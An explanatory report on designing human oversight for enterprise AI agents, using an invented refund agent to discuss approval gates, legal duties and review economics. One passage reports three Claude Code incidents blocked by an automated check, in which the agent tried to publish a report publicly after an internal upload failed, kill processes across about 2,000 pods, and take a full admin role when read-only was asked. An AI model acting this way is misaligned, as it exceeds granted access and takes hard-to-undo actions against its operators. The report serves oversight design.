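# Human oversight of enterprise AI agents: where people should stay involved and what data each use case needs

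## What enterprise agents do and where people fit in

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by querying a database, sending a message or making a payment. The model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in response to text. The tools are ordinary software that turns the model's text into actions, such as changing a customer record or transferring money. Companies now use agents for work that employees used to do. Human oversight is how people direct, check and correct that work.

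There is no consensus on the definition of "agent", according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The programmer Willison (2025) noted down a short definition at a workshop run by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models: "Agents are models using tools in a loop". The loop here is a cycle of steps that repeats until the job ends, which is different from the loop in the older phrase "human in the loop".

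Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). One agent prepared insurance approvals for clinicians, another helped sales staff look after customers, and a third sorted software incidents for engineers. About half of the surveyed systems served the company's own employees and 40% served outside customers. Two thirds could take minutes or longer to respond, and jobs that allow this delay often leave time for human oversight too. The sample leans towards the researchers' own networks and towards deployments that worked, so it probably overstates how well enterprise agents perform in general.

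### One job from start to finish

Suppose an online retailer, invented here along with its figures, uses an agent to handle 1,000 refund requests a day. Of these, 900 average €30 and 100 average €600, so the large requests make up €60,000 of the €87,000 that customers ask for. The agent decides 2% of requests wrongly, or 20 a day, with the same error rate for small and large requests. Some of these errors are refunds that customers had no right to, and others are refusals of refunds that were due. Each review by an employee takes four minutes and costs €3.

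A typical request goes like this:

1. The agent reads the customer's message and works out which order it concerns and what went wrong.
2. It looks up the order, the payment, the delivery record and any earlier refunds.
3. It finds the part of the returns policy that applies.
4. It plans what remains to be done, such as asking for a photograph of the damage.
5. It decides whether to pay in full, pay in part, refuse or pass the case to an employee.
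6. If it decides to pay, it sends an instruction to the payment system.
7. It reads the reply to confirm that the payment went through.
8. It writes to the customer and records the outcome.

Steps 2 and 6 depend on tool calls. A tool call is a request by the agent to run a tool with stated arguments, such as "refund €30 to the card used for this order". The model writes the request, and other software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then chooses the next step. For example, if the delivery record shows that the parcel is still on its way, the agent can drop its plan to refund the order as lost and write to the customer instead.

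Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, divides each turn of this cycle into five operations: the agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant stored material, proposes an action, submits the proposal to a check, and executes the action. The check is the important operation for oversight, and a company can use almost anything for it, from an automatic test that the amount does not exceed the order value to approval by an employee. An approval gate is a check that makes the agent wait until a person approves or rejects the proposed action.

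The software around the model also has to stop the cycle. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) describes limits on the number of steps, the cost of each step and the time a job may take. Without such limits, an agent can repeat the cycle indefinitely and keep running up charges. The limits don't prevent an agent from finishing promptly with the wrong answer. If the refund agent picks the wrong order in step 1, every later step can run correctly, and the payment it proposes will come with a genuine delivery record and policy clause, both for the wrong purchase.

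### How this differs from a chatbot and from fixed automation

A chatbot at the same retailer could explain the returns policy. A bad explanation might hurt the customer, but no money would move until a person acted on the answer, whereas an agent can move money without a person taking that step.

Fixed automation can also take actions, such as refunding any order under €50 once the warehouse scans the returned parcel. It gives the same result every time, but it can't handle a customer who returned two items in one box and wants a refund for one. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows from agents by what determines the next step. In a workflow, programmers set the path in code and the model fills in parts of it. In an agent, the model chooses its own steps and tools as it goes. Anthropic recommends the simplest design that does the job, which may mean no agent at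 all.

Most deployed systems sit between the two. Of the 20 that Pan and colleagues studied in depth, 16 followed a structured sequence. The insurance agent always looked up coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks, and had freedom only within each stage. Just one of the 20 explored without such constraints, and it did so in an isolated test environment. (The word "agent" covers both kinds from here on, since both make tool calls.)

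The difference affects where an approval gate can go. If the sequence is fixed, the designers know that the money moves at step 6 and can place the gate there. If the model chooses its own path, they can't rely on a step number, so it is safer to attach the gate to the payment tool itself, where it applies whatever route the agent took.

### The places a person can occupy

Better models do not necessarily need fewer people around them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A company can require a very capable agent to consult someone before every action, or let a modest one run alone on a narrow task. The paper describes five roles for the user, ranging from operator, who directs the work and asks the agent for help, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer. It helps a company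 setting up an agent to be more specific about when the person steps in, and there are roughly six possibilities.

People can first be involved before the agent runs, by writing rules for which tools it has, how much it may pay and what procedure it must follow. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the minimum access that its task requires. If the retailer's payment tool can send money only to the card that paid for the order, that rule holds for all 1,000 requests and takes no review time. But these rules cover only the situations that the person writing them foresaw.

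A person can also approve a plan. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a user asks for research on the economic impact of generative AI. The agent drafts a plan, and the user adds or deletes steps before any work starts. In a more autonomous version, the user sends comments and waits for a new draft. Reviewing the plan makes sense for a long job, such as repaying 400 customers whom the retailer has charged twice, because the reviewer could catch a mistake that would otherwise recur 400 times. It would be wasted effort on a €30 refund. The reviewer sees the plan before most of the evidence is available, though, and approving it gives little assurance that the agent will carry it out correctly.

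The approval gate comes later, when the evidence is available and the agent has proposed a specific action for a person to approve. Companies can make this gate strict or loose. In IMDA's payment example, an agent may need approval for every payment, only for payments above a set amount, or for none, in which case the payments are audited afterwards. In one of Pan and colleagues' cases, an agent recommended fixes for faults in running software, and engineers decided whether to carry them out.

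Watching with power to stop means that a person sees the agent's activity as it happens and can pause it. Over an eight-hour day, the refund agent would finish a case about every 29 seconds. A proper review takes four minutes, so the person watching couldn't judge individual refunds, but they could notice patterns, such as refunds for one brand of kettle tripling since lunch.

People also handle escalated cases, which are cases or actions passed to them because a rule, a risk score or the agent itself triggered the handoff. In a 2025 demonstration described in Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator handed control to the user when a site required login or payment details. Some of the teams in Pan and colleagues' study had a second model score the agent's answers and sent those with low confidence to experts. Escalation depends on the trigger,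 so a wrong decision that scores as confident goes through without review.

Checking samples afterwards covers some of that gap, and the same teams also reviewed a random share of the high-confidence answers. Sampling gives an estimate of how often the agent is wrong, including in cases that weren't flagged, but it comes too late to stop the payments it examines. If the retailer checked 50 random cases a day, it would spend €150 and find one wrong decision on average, provided the reviewer missed nothing.

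A company can use several of these at once, and at this volume it more or less has to, because reviewing every refund before payment would take almost 67 hours of work each day and cost €3,000 a day.

### In, on and out of the loop

Companies and governments usually describe these arrangements as having a human "in the loop," "on the loop" or "out of the loop," phrases that come from engineering and the military. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces "human in the loop" to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those that contained a human and those that did not. The three-way distinction is familiar from the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes a weapon as having a human in the loop if it uses force only on a human command, on the loop if a human oversees it and can override it, and out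 of the loop if it acts without human input or interaction.

The definitions are hard to apply because the answer depends on which process they are applied to. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the process is driving the car, the driver who steers and switches the system on is in the loop. If the process is only keeping speed and distance, the same driver is on the loop. The table shows the same problem with the refund agent by applying Human Rights Watch's definitions first to a single payment and then to the refund service as a whole.

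| What the person does | If the loop is one payment | If the loop is the whole refund service |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the rules beforehand | Out | In |
| Approves a plan | In if the plan names that payment, otherwise out | In |
| Approves one action | In | In |
| Watches with power to stop | On | On |
| Handles escalated cases | In for those cases, out for the rest | In for part of the work |
| Checks samples afterwards | Out, because the money has gone | On, because the findings can halt or change the service |

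Definitions of keeping a human in the loop differ. A retailer whose staff never look at a refund before it goes out could say that it keeps humans in the loop because people wrote the refund policy. But DiNapoli cites a former NATO secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, who counts a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. Human Rights Watch similarly treats a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous when the supervision is very limited. Both phrases are tolerable as shorthand, but a company choosing controls will do better to name the action, the person responsible and when that person can still change the outcome.

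### Where an agent's knowledge comes from

Both a reviewer and the agent can judge a refund only against the retailer's policy and what the retailer knows about the order. The agent gets its information in four ways.

The first is training. The model's original training teaches it language and roughly what refunds are, but nothing about this retailer's orders. A company can add to that training by fine-tuning, which changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 14 did not fine-tune. Teams found that fine-tuning took a lot of work and had to be repeated when the underlying model changed. Fine-tuning on poor examples also has dangers.

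Instructions are the text the company gives the model for every job. They set out its role and limits, and may include the full returns policy. Retrieval means finding documents or records when a question comes in and adding them to the model's input, as the refund agent does in steps 2 and 3. Agent memory consists of notes or past cases that an agent saves and uses in later work, such as a note that a certain customer's parcels often go to a neighbour. All of these have to fit into the model's limited input. Zhou and colleagues point out that memory, tool descriptions and the model's own working compete for the same space.

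These sources can contradict one another. Suppose the retailer cuts its return period from 30 days to 14 and someone updates the agent's instructions. The agent may still retrieve an old copy of the policy from the document store, and a saved note from last spring may still list the period as 30 days. A model fine-tuned on last year's decisions has also learned from hundreds of refunds approved on day 20, and editing a document will not undo that training.

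### Why the use case comes first

A use case is a particular job given to an agent, with its inputs, decisions, permitted actions and standard of success. The use case determines which errors matter. For example, IMDA says an agent that executes financial transactions must be highly accurate, while people can tolerate more mistakes from one that summarises internal meetings.

One important error the refund agent can make is refunding the same order twice. To avoid this, it needs the record of earlier refunds, including any that a shop assistant made by hand. An employee at an approval gate needs the same record, because without it the second refund looks exactly like a valid first one, even on a careful reading. A clumsy sentence in the letter to the customer is a minor error, so occasional sampling is enough, and the only data needed is some examples of good letters.

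If the retailer used the same model to summarise complaints for a monthly meeting, the error to worry about would be a common complaint missing from the summary, not a double payment. The agent would need every complaint but no access to payments, and a reviewer could usefully check the summary against a random sample of the original complaints. The retailer therefore has to decide which errors it cares about before it can sensibly choose what reviewers do and which records to connect.

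## What counts as meaningful human involvement

Requiring an employee to approve refunds does not ensure that they can tell a good refund from a bad one, or that rejecting one has any effect. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and manuals for risk-scoring tools. Some called for "meaningful" human oversight, but none of those defined it. The only point common to them was that rubber-stamping, or approving something without examining it, did not qualify.

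### Conditions for effective oversight

A definition came three years later from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They conclude that a person's oversight is effective if and only if the person has:

- causal power, meaning that they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
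- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation, including which action would help;
- self-control, meaning that they can choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes being able to keep their attention on the job;
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other interests.

These are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the job. For a company, they become fairly ordinary questions about authority, evidence, skill, time and incentives.

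A reviewer can have less authority than it appears. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's decisions by default. The refund agent has a subtler version of this problem. If the retailer attaches the approval gate to the payment tool, the reviewer sees only the payments that the agent proposes. When the agent wrongly refuses a refund, it makes no payment request, so the reviewer never sees the case and can't reverse the refusal. To cover these cases, the retailer would also need a gate on the refusal message, or a way for customers to have an employee review a refusal.

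The reviewer also needs the customer's message and the records the agent looked up. The agent's summary is a poor substitute, because it can be just as convincing when the agent has picked the wrong order. Even with the full record, seeing the agent's answer first can make people notice mainly the facts that fit it. As one remedy, Sterz and colleagues discuss showing the system's output only after the person has reached a view. The refund reviewer could look at the photograph and the order before seeing the proposed amount, although this would probably slow each review.

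Competence is not part of the definition, but someone without it is unlikely to have enough epistemic access. Practising on cases the system got wrong can help people recognise errors later. Competence can also fade. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, industry analyst Fern Halper observes that when AI takes over the work of junior staff, they don't learn how to resolve the difficult cases passed to them. After a few years, the retailer could have reviewers who have never decided a refund on their own.

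Time is easier to calculate. At four minutes a review, one person working eight hours without breaks can review 120 refunds. If the retailer sends that person 400 a day, each gets 72 seconds. Time pressure mainly limits what the reviewer can find out, but in extreme cases it also takes away their power to decide. For example, if a gate approved any refund left unanswered for a minute, some refunds would go through before anyone reviewed them whenever the queue was long.

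Finally, disagreeing must not be harder for the reviewer than approving. A reviewer who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful refund through if they can't easily explain what is wrong with it. A bonus for cases closed per hour would have a similar effect. Dan Leiva, who runs an AI advisory firm, told TechTarget that if there is a penalty for objecting, "no one's going to push the red button". But people who expect to justify their decisions may review cases more carefully. A reasonable compromise is to ask for short reasons for rejections and for some approvals, so that approving isn't always the easier choice.

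### What researchers have added since 2024

Later work has kept these conditions but focuses on the job and the organisation more than the individual reviewer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on co-design workshops and on research into what makes work satisfying. It argues that designers can't prevent ill intentions but could make suitable ones more likely by making the work motivating. A dull job also threatens self-control, because people's minds wander when they watch a system that almost never fails. On this view, a company whose reviewers approve everything should examine the job before blaming the reviewers.

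*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, describes oversight as work that an organisation deliberately assigns, often to several people. It recommends at least three layers. At the retailer, real-time oversight would be the employee who rejects a refund. Systemic oversight would be the team that notices the agent misreading parcels with two items in them and rewrites its instructions. Compliance oversight would be the officer who checks that refusals respect consumer law and the company's contracts. An employee who corrects the same mistake 30 times a week but has nobody to report it to is providing only real-time oversight.

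The framework's criteria also include whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe. Measuring these results is useful because a company can document its reviewers' authority, training and screens and still not know whether they catch anything. Catching errors isn't enough, though. A reviewer who rejected all 1,000 of a day's decisions would catch all 20 errors but also block 980 correct decisions. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat error detection as a less demanding standard than "synergy," in which the person intervenes on the wrong outputs and leaves the correct ones alone.

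Agents make meaningful human involvement harder because they act quickly and in sequence. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one concern. The study focuses mainly on agents that deal with other agents, sometimes from other organisations. A retailer could face this problem if customers began using their own agents to claim refunds, because requests could then grow much faster than the number of reviewers.

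### What the law requires in December 2026

The laws discussed here impose duties for particular kinds of decisions, and none requires a person to approve everything an agent does. A company therefore has to classify its use case before it knows which duties apply.

The EU's AI Act applies its oversight duties only to "high-risk" systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or produces credit scores that can keep someone from getting a loan. Customer refunds are not among the examples, and the refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that ranked applicants for the retailer's warehouse jobs probably would be. The company should write down its reasoning. Calling a system "just a chatbot" does not settle the question, according to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, because classification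 depends on what the system is for and how the company actually uses it.

For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the oversight rule. The provider, which is the company that supplies the system, must build it so that the people assigned to oversee it can:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
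- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every system needs all of them in full. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has a matching duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

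Compared with the research, the legal text covers power well and knowledge fairly well. Sterz and colleagues note that it does little to address intentions directly and that its list covers the system's output but not the input. A reviewer could therefore understand what "refund €600" means but not have the customer's original message. Article 14 does not mention time or protection from penalties, although a court might read both into the "support" that Article 26 requires.

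Neither article's oversight duties apply yet. The duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It came into force on 27 July 2026. The rules cover a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

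One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covered quality management. Ordinary deployers such as the retailer must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate AI systems. This duty is softer than the original one, which was to ensure AI literacy.

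Data protection law instead depends on how a decision affects a person. Lawmakers have been revising these rules, so a company should check the current wording and start dates before relying on the versions that the EU adopted in 2016 and the UK and California adopted in 2025.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Where it permits such decisions because of a contract or consent, the person affected can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Refusing a €30 refund is unlikely to count as a significant effect, but refusing €600 to someone who is short of money might.

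The word "solely" leaves a gap because, as Green argues, a literal reading lets even a nominal human step take a decision outside the rule, which rewards companies for adding a rubber stamp. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. By analogy, calling the refund agent's output a "recommendation" might not do much to help the retailer avoid the rule if its staff nearly always follow that output.

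Regulators have also tried to close the gap by warning in their guidance that if people agree with a system too often, its decisions count as solely automated. But that test works badly for an accurate agent. The refund agent is right 98% of the time, so a perfect reviewer handling 120 typical cases would reject two or three of them, and an inattentive reviewer would reject none. Their agreement rates would be about 98% and 100%, too close to distinguish the two reviewers reliably from one day's figures.

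Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act is more permissive than the GDPR about when companies may use such decisions, but for significant ones it keeps safeguards that include the right to human intervention and the right to contest the outcome. California's 2025 regulations on automated decision-making set more specific requirements for human involvement. To count, the person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is close to what the research literature recommends. The regulations cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and existing uses must comply by 1 January 2027. Ordinary retail refunds don't appear to be covered.

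Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published by IMDA, is non-binding guidance. It applies to agents generally and leaves companies to decide which actions need approval.

### A human check that failed

Green recounts the first known US arrest caused by faulty facial recognition. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong. As with an approval gate, software made a proposal and officers decided whether to act on it, though the software was not a language model.

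The officers formally had the power that oversight requires, since software can't arrest anyone. They also had some evidence against the match, if the error was as clear as Green describes. But they apparently did not investigate independently before acting. Detroit's police chief has admitted that the system is wrong 96% of the time. Police in London who used live facial recognition also trusted it too much, judging its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

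In the EU, Article 14 will set a special rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police, so it might not apply to a case like Detroit's.

The three companies behind the Detroit system blamed the people operating it. So did the police chief, who said on television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Green thinks this largely misplaces the responsibility. The officers should have investigated properly, but the department's leaders chose a poorly tested technology, known to be less accurate on Black faces, for the US city with the largest share of Black residents.

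### The objection that oversight shifts blame

Detroit illustrates Green's broader argument that people can't reliably do what oversight policies ask of them. Green argues that requiring human oversight nevertheless reassures everyone that the system is safe, so organisations adopt systems they would otherwise have had to improve or abandon. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee closest to the decision, who had little influence over how the system worked.

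The evidence for the claim about people comes from experiments and field studies in which participants deferred to wrong outputs and overrode correct ones. Explanations sometimes made them trust wrong outputs more, and training reduced the tendency to defer but did not remove it. Most of this research predates language-model agents, so how often reviewers catch agents' errors needs to be studied separately. But Green also gives a reason that should apply to agents. Organisations usually adopt software because it outperforms their staff in some respect, and then ask the same staff to check it. Judging an algorithm's prediction can be harder than making the prediction.

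An organisation can then promote its algorithm's strengths and point to human review when criticised. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers get. When critics objected, it described the same algorithm as a "second opinion" that staff review. The retailer could end up doing something similar if it advertised instant AI refunds, gave its reviewer 72 seconds per case, and told an angry customer that a trained employee had approved the decision.

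Sterz and colleagues accept much of the evidence but think it is too early to dismiss human oversight. They cite studies in which operators did catch automated errors. Green also mentions one such study, in which staff overrode many of a child welfare tool's mistakes. If the results are mixed, it makes sense to ask what separates the arrangements that work from those that don't, and the four conditions are meant to answer that question.

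Sterz and colleagues' definition also affects who can be blamed for an error. They argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A reviewer who lacked any one of these for a particular refund was therefore not responsible for preventing the error, even if the log records their approval. This seems right, but an employer can still discipline someone who was not morally responsible, and Sterz and colleagues caution against treating their account as a blueprint for the law. Reviewers would be safer if the company wrote the principle into its disciplinary rules.

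Another response is to spread the responsibility. Gaube and colleagues also worry that badly designed oversight gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". In their layered approach, named people are responsible for the agent's design and for compliance, so the frontline reviewer isn't the only person accountable for a failure. This helps only if those people can change or withdraw the system.

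Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than simply removing the human. An agency would have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then get public approval before it starts. A private retailer has no equivalent of public approval, but its board can still require the written justification and evidence before launch. Green notes that much of the analysis applies outside government.

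These replies don't answer one part of the objection, which is that even perfect reviewers can't fix a system whose purpose is wrong. If the returns policy unlawfully denies refunds on faulty goods, a reviewer who applies it correctly will approve every unlawful refusal, and the review will make those refusals look more legitimate. Green's argument is therefore strongest when a company uses human review to justify launching an agent it would not otherwise trust. It is weaker when the company has independent grounds for trusting the agent and can show what the reviewer adds.

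### A checklist for the refund agent

An auditor should look for records that the company created as the work happened. IAPP reports that many teams, when asked who oversees a system, point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough, but a chart doesn't show what anyone did. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site and not official guidance, suggests picking one decision and asking whether the organisation could reconstruct it six months later, including what the reviewer saw and which model version produced the recommendation.

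For the refund agent, the auditor could pick some approvals, some rejections and some refusals that no employee saw, then work through the following items.

| What the auditor checks | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|
| The company has decided which laws apply to this use case | A dated and approved note giving the reasons, including why the agent is or is not high-risk under the AI Act |
| Someone senior is responsible for the decision to use the agent | The launch approval, with that person's name and the evidence they relied on |
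| A named employee has authority to reject refunds | A written assignment covering the dates of the sampled cases, including who stands in during absences |
| A rejection stops the money | Payment records showing that rejected refunds did not go out |
| An employee can reverse a wrong refusal | Records of refusals that customers challenged, with the outcome and any payment made |
| The reviewer could see the evidence | A saved copy of the review screen, with the customer's message, order, delivery record, earlier refunds, policy clause and model version |
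| The reviewer knows the work | Training records, including results on practice cases where the agent was wrong, and proof of training on the current returns policy |
| The reviewer had enough time | Opening and decision times for each case, and the number of cases per shift, compared with the four minutes a proper review takes |
| The reviewer could stay attentive | Rotas showing shift lengths, breaks and other duties |
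| Disagreeing carries no penalty | Bonus rules, performance targets and disciplinary rules, along with the appraisals of the reviewers who reject most often |
| Rejecting is not much more work than approving | The forms and steps for each, with the average time that reviewers spend on them |
| Repeated errors lead to changes | A log linking groups of rejections to changes in the agent's instructions, data or permissions |
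| Review reduces harm | Results from cases with known errors, showing how many the reviewers stopped and how many correct decisions they blocked |

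## Choosing which steps need a person

Reviewers with the authority, evidence and time to do the job properly are expensive, so a company has to decide where to use them. If the retailer's staff checked all 1,000 requests each day, they would spend most of their 67 hours on €30 refunds that the agent had already decided correctly. Deciding step by step makes more sense, because a single refund involves actions as different as reading a delivery record and sending money.

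### What to ask about each step

The first question is whether the company owes anyone a human decision, because the answer can settle whether a step needs a person. The duty may come from a law, a contract or a promise on the retailer's own website. Where it applies, the company can't skip the review to save money. Refusing €600 to a customer who is short of money could require a human decision for this reason.

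Next, the retailer should see whether software can check the result by a fixed rule. A rule can confirm that a refund doesn't exceed the price of the order, that the money is going back to the card used for the purchase, and that nobody has already refunded the item. Software can run these checks on every request, and a person who repeats them adds little. But no simple rule can determine from a photograph whether the courier or the customer cracked a kettle. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people supervise agents, notes that an agent's code is comparatively easy to check because engineers can run it and see if it works. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take significant effort.

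For steps that no rule can check, the retailer should estimate how much harm a mistake would do, which may go beyond the money involved. For example, a letter sent to the wrong customer involves no payment, but it could disclose someone else's address and purchases.

Reversibility matters as much as size. An action is reversible if the company can fully undo it at small cost. A mistaken €30 refund is not reversible, since recovering the money would probably take more than €30 of staff time. Saving an email as a draft is reversible, and *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) contrasts a workflow that does this with one that sends the email. The retailer can also make some steps reversible, which may be cheaper than reviewing them. If it holds all payments until 6 p.m., an employee who notices a problem at 3 p.m. can still cancel that day's refunds.

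Effects outside the company are often the hardest to undo, because a company can correct its own records but can't take back a document that an outsider has read. Sometimes an action is harmful only because of its destination, as when an agent leaks a sales report by copying it to a public website instead of a colleague's folder.

The retailer should also ask how new the case is. The agent's 2% error rate comes from ordinary requests, so the rate is unknown when the retailer starts selling refurbished phones or switches the agent to a different model. A person should review the new cases until there are enough results to estimate it.

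Singapore's IMDA suggests similar triggers for human approval, including high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour by the agent. Some security specialists prefer to list the types of action that need approval. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, describes an emerging practice in which an agent must get a person's cryptographic sign-off before any financial transfer, code deployment or access to sensitive data. Such a list is easy to audit, but "any financial transfer" would include every €30 refund, so the retailer would still need a threshold.

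Three incidents inside Anthropic are useful examples of what needs stopping. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes actions that an automated check blocked while the company's staff were using Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
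- During a long session, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small units of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.
- Someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

Publishing the report would have had effects outside the company, and the deletions would have been large and hard to undo. The administrator role is harder to classify. Granting it causes no immediate loss, and someone could withdraw it a minute later, but until then the agent's other actions could cause greater losses. A company should therefore judge a change of permissions by the worst action that the new permissions allow. In all three incidents, the agent improvised a step while working on a legitimate task, so requiring approval only for the steps people expected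 would not have caught them.

### When a review pays for itself

A company can combine several of these criteria in one calculation. Suppose the agent is wrong in a share *p* of cases and each error costs *L*. Without review, the expected loss per case is *p* × *L*. If a reviewer stops a share *d* of the errors (the detection rate), review saves *p* × *d* × *L* per case.

Each review costs *c*. There is a further cost when the reviewer stops an action that was correct. A share 1 − *p* of actions are correct, the reviewer wrongly stops a share *f* of those, and each wrongful stop costs *M*, perhaps in extra work and an annoyed customer. Review therefore pays when:

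*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M*

For the refund agent, *p* is 2% and *c* is €3. For now, the calculation assumes that the reviewer never stops a correct refund, so *f* is zero, and that a wrong refund loses the full amount. Review then breaks even when the refund equals *c* / (*p* × *d*). The table compares an invented detection rate (*d*) of 60% with 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that paid testers stopped in an experiment run for Anthropic.

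| Detection rate | Saved by reviewing a €600 refund | Saved by reviewing a €30 refund | Refund at which a €3 review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | €7.20 | €0.36 | €250 |
| 13.6% | €1.63 | €0.08 | About €1,100 |

At a detection rate of 60%, reviewing the 100 large refunds costs €300 a day and saves €720, but reviewing the 900 small ones costs €2,700 and saves €324. At 13.6%, even the large refunds aren't worth reviewing, because the retailer would spend €300 to save €163. The retailer can't know its own reviewers' detection rate until it tests them.

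Wrongly stopping correct refunds raises the break-even refund. If the reviewer stops 5% of correct refunds and each mistake costs €20, a review effectively costs €3.98 instead of €3. At a 60% detection rate, the break-even refund then rises from €250 to about €330.

A small refund can still be worth reviewing if there is good reason to doubt it. Reviewing a €30 refund breaks even when the agent is wrong in about one case in six. On average it is wrong in one case in 50, but the error rate might reach one in six for requests with missing delivery records or blurred photographs.

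The formula also lets the retailer compare review with improving the agent. Without review, errors cost the retailer €1,740 a day. Halving the error rate would save €870, about twice the €420 that reviewing large refunds saves after paying the reviewer. Better delivery records might therefore be a better investment than a second reviewer, depending on what they cost.

### What the formula leaves out

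This calculation can't account for rights. If a customer is entitled to have a person reconsider a refusal, the retailer must provide that review even when it would save only 36 cents. Adding a fine to *L* wouldn't really solve the problem, because the calculation would still let the retailer ignore the right whenever the fine was small enough.

Average losses can also understate the harm of a rare, very large error. Suppose the agent could issue refunds in bulk, and one bulk payment in a million wrongly sent out €2 million. The expected loss would be €2 per payment, and a reviewer who catches 60% of these errors would save €1.20 of it. That is less than the €3 cost of the review, but a retailer that couldn't survive losing €2 million should pay for it anyway.

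It also cannot know that the rate is one in a million. After 1,000 bulk payments without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the same review would be worth €3,600. For rare and very large losses, the formula depends almost entirely on an error rate that nobody knows, so a fixed rule such as "a person approves every bulk payment" is safer.

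The third omission is that errors can share a cause. If the agent keeps retrieving the old returns policy after the retailer cuts the window from 30 days to 14, it will wrongly approve returns made between day 15 and day 30. Catching one of these errors lets the retailer correct the source and prevent the rest, which is worth much more than stopping a single refund. But a reviewer whose screen shows the same old policy will probably approve all of these returns too. The detection rate for this kind of error could be close to zero even if the overall rate is 60%, and adding reviewers with the same screen won't help. Someone needs to check the case against a separate copy of the current policy.

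### Four ways to use reviewers' time

Approving every action gives a person the chance to stop each mistake before it happens, but the number of approvals grows with the number of actions. If the refund agent makes eight tool calls for each of 1,000 daily requests, a person would face 8,000 prompts a day, mostly for harmless lookups. People who see that many prompts tend to start approving them out of habit. Approval is better reserved for a few high-stakes actions, and the company has to decide what happens when nobody answers. In one workflow that Tang and colleagues examined, a model improves a piece of content and a person approves or rejects it through Slack or email before publication. If nobody responds in time, the approval request goes to a manager.

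Having a person approve the plan is worthwhile for a job such as repaying the 400 customers the retailer charged twice. If each is owed €30, the repayments total €12,000. If the plan has a 5% chance of containing an error that affects every payment, and a reviewer would catch 60% of such errors, the review saves an expected €360 and costs €22.50 for half an hour of the reviewer's time.

People also seem more willing to push back on plans. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve single actions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. Most single actions are also probably harmless, so even careful reviewers would reject relatively few of them.

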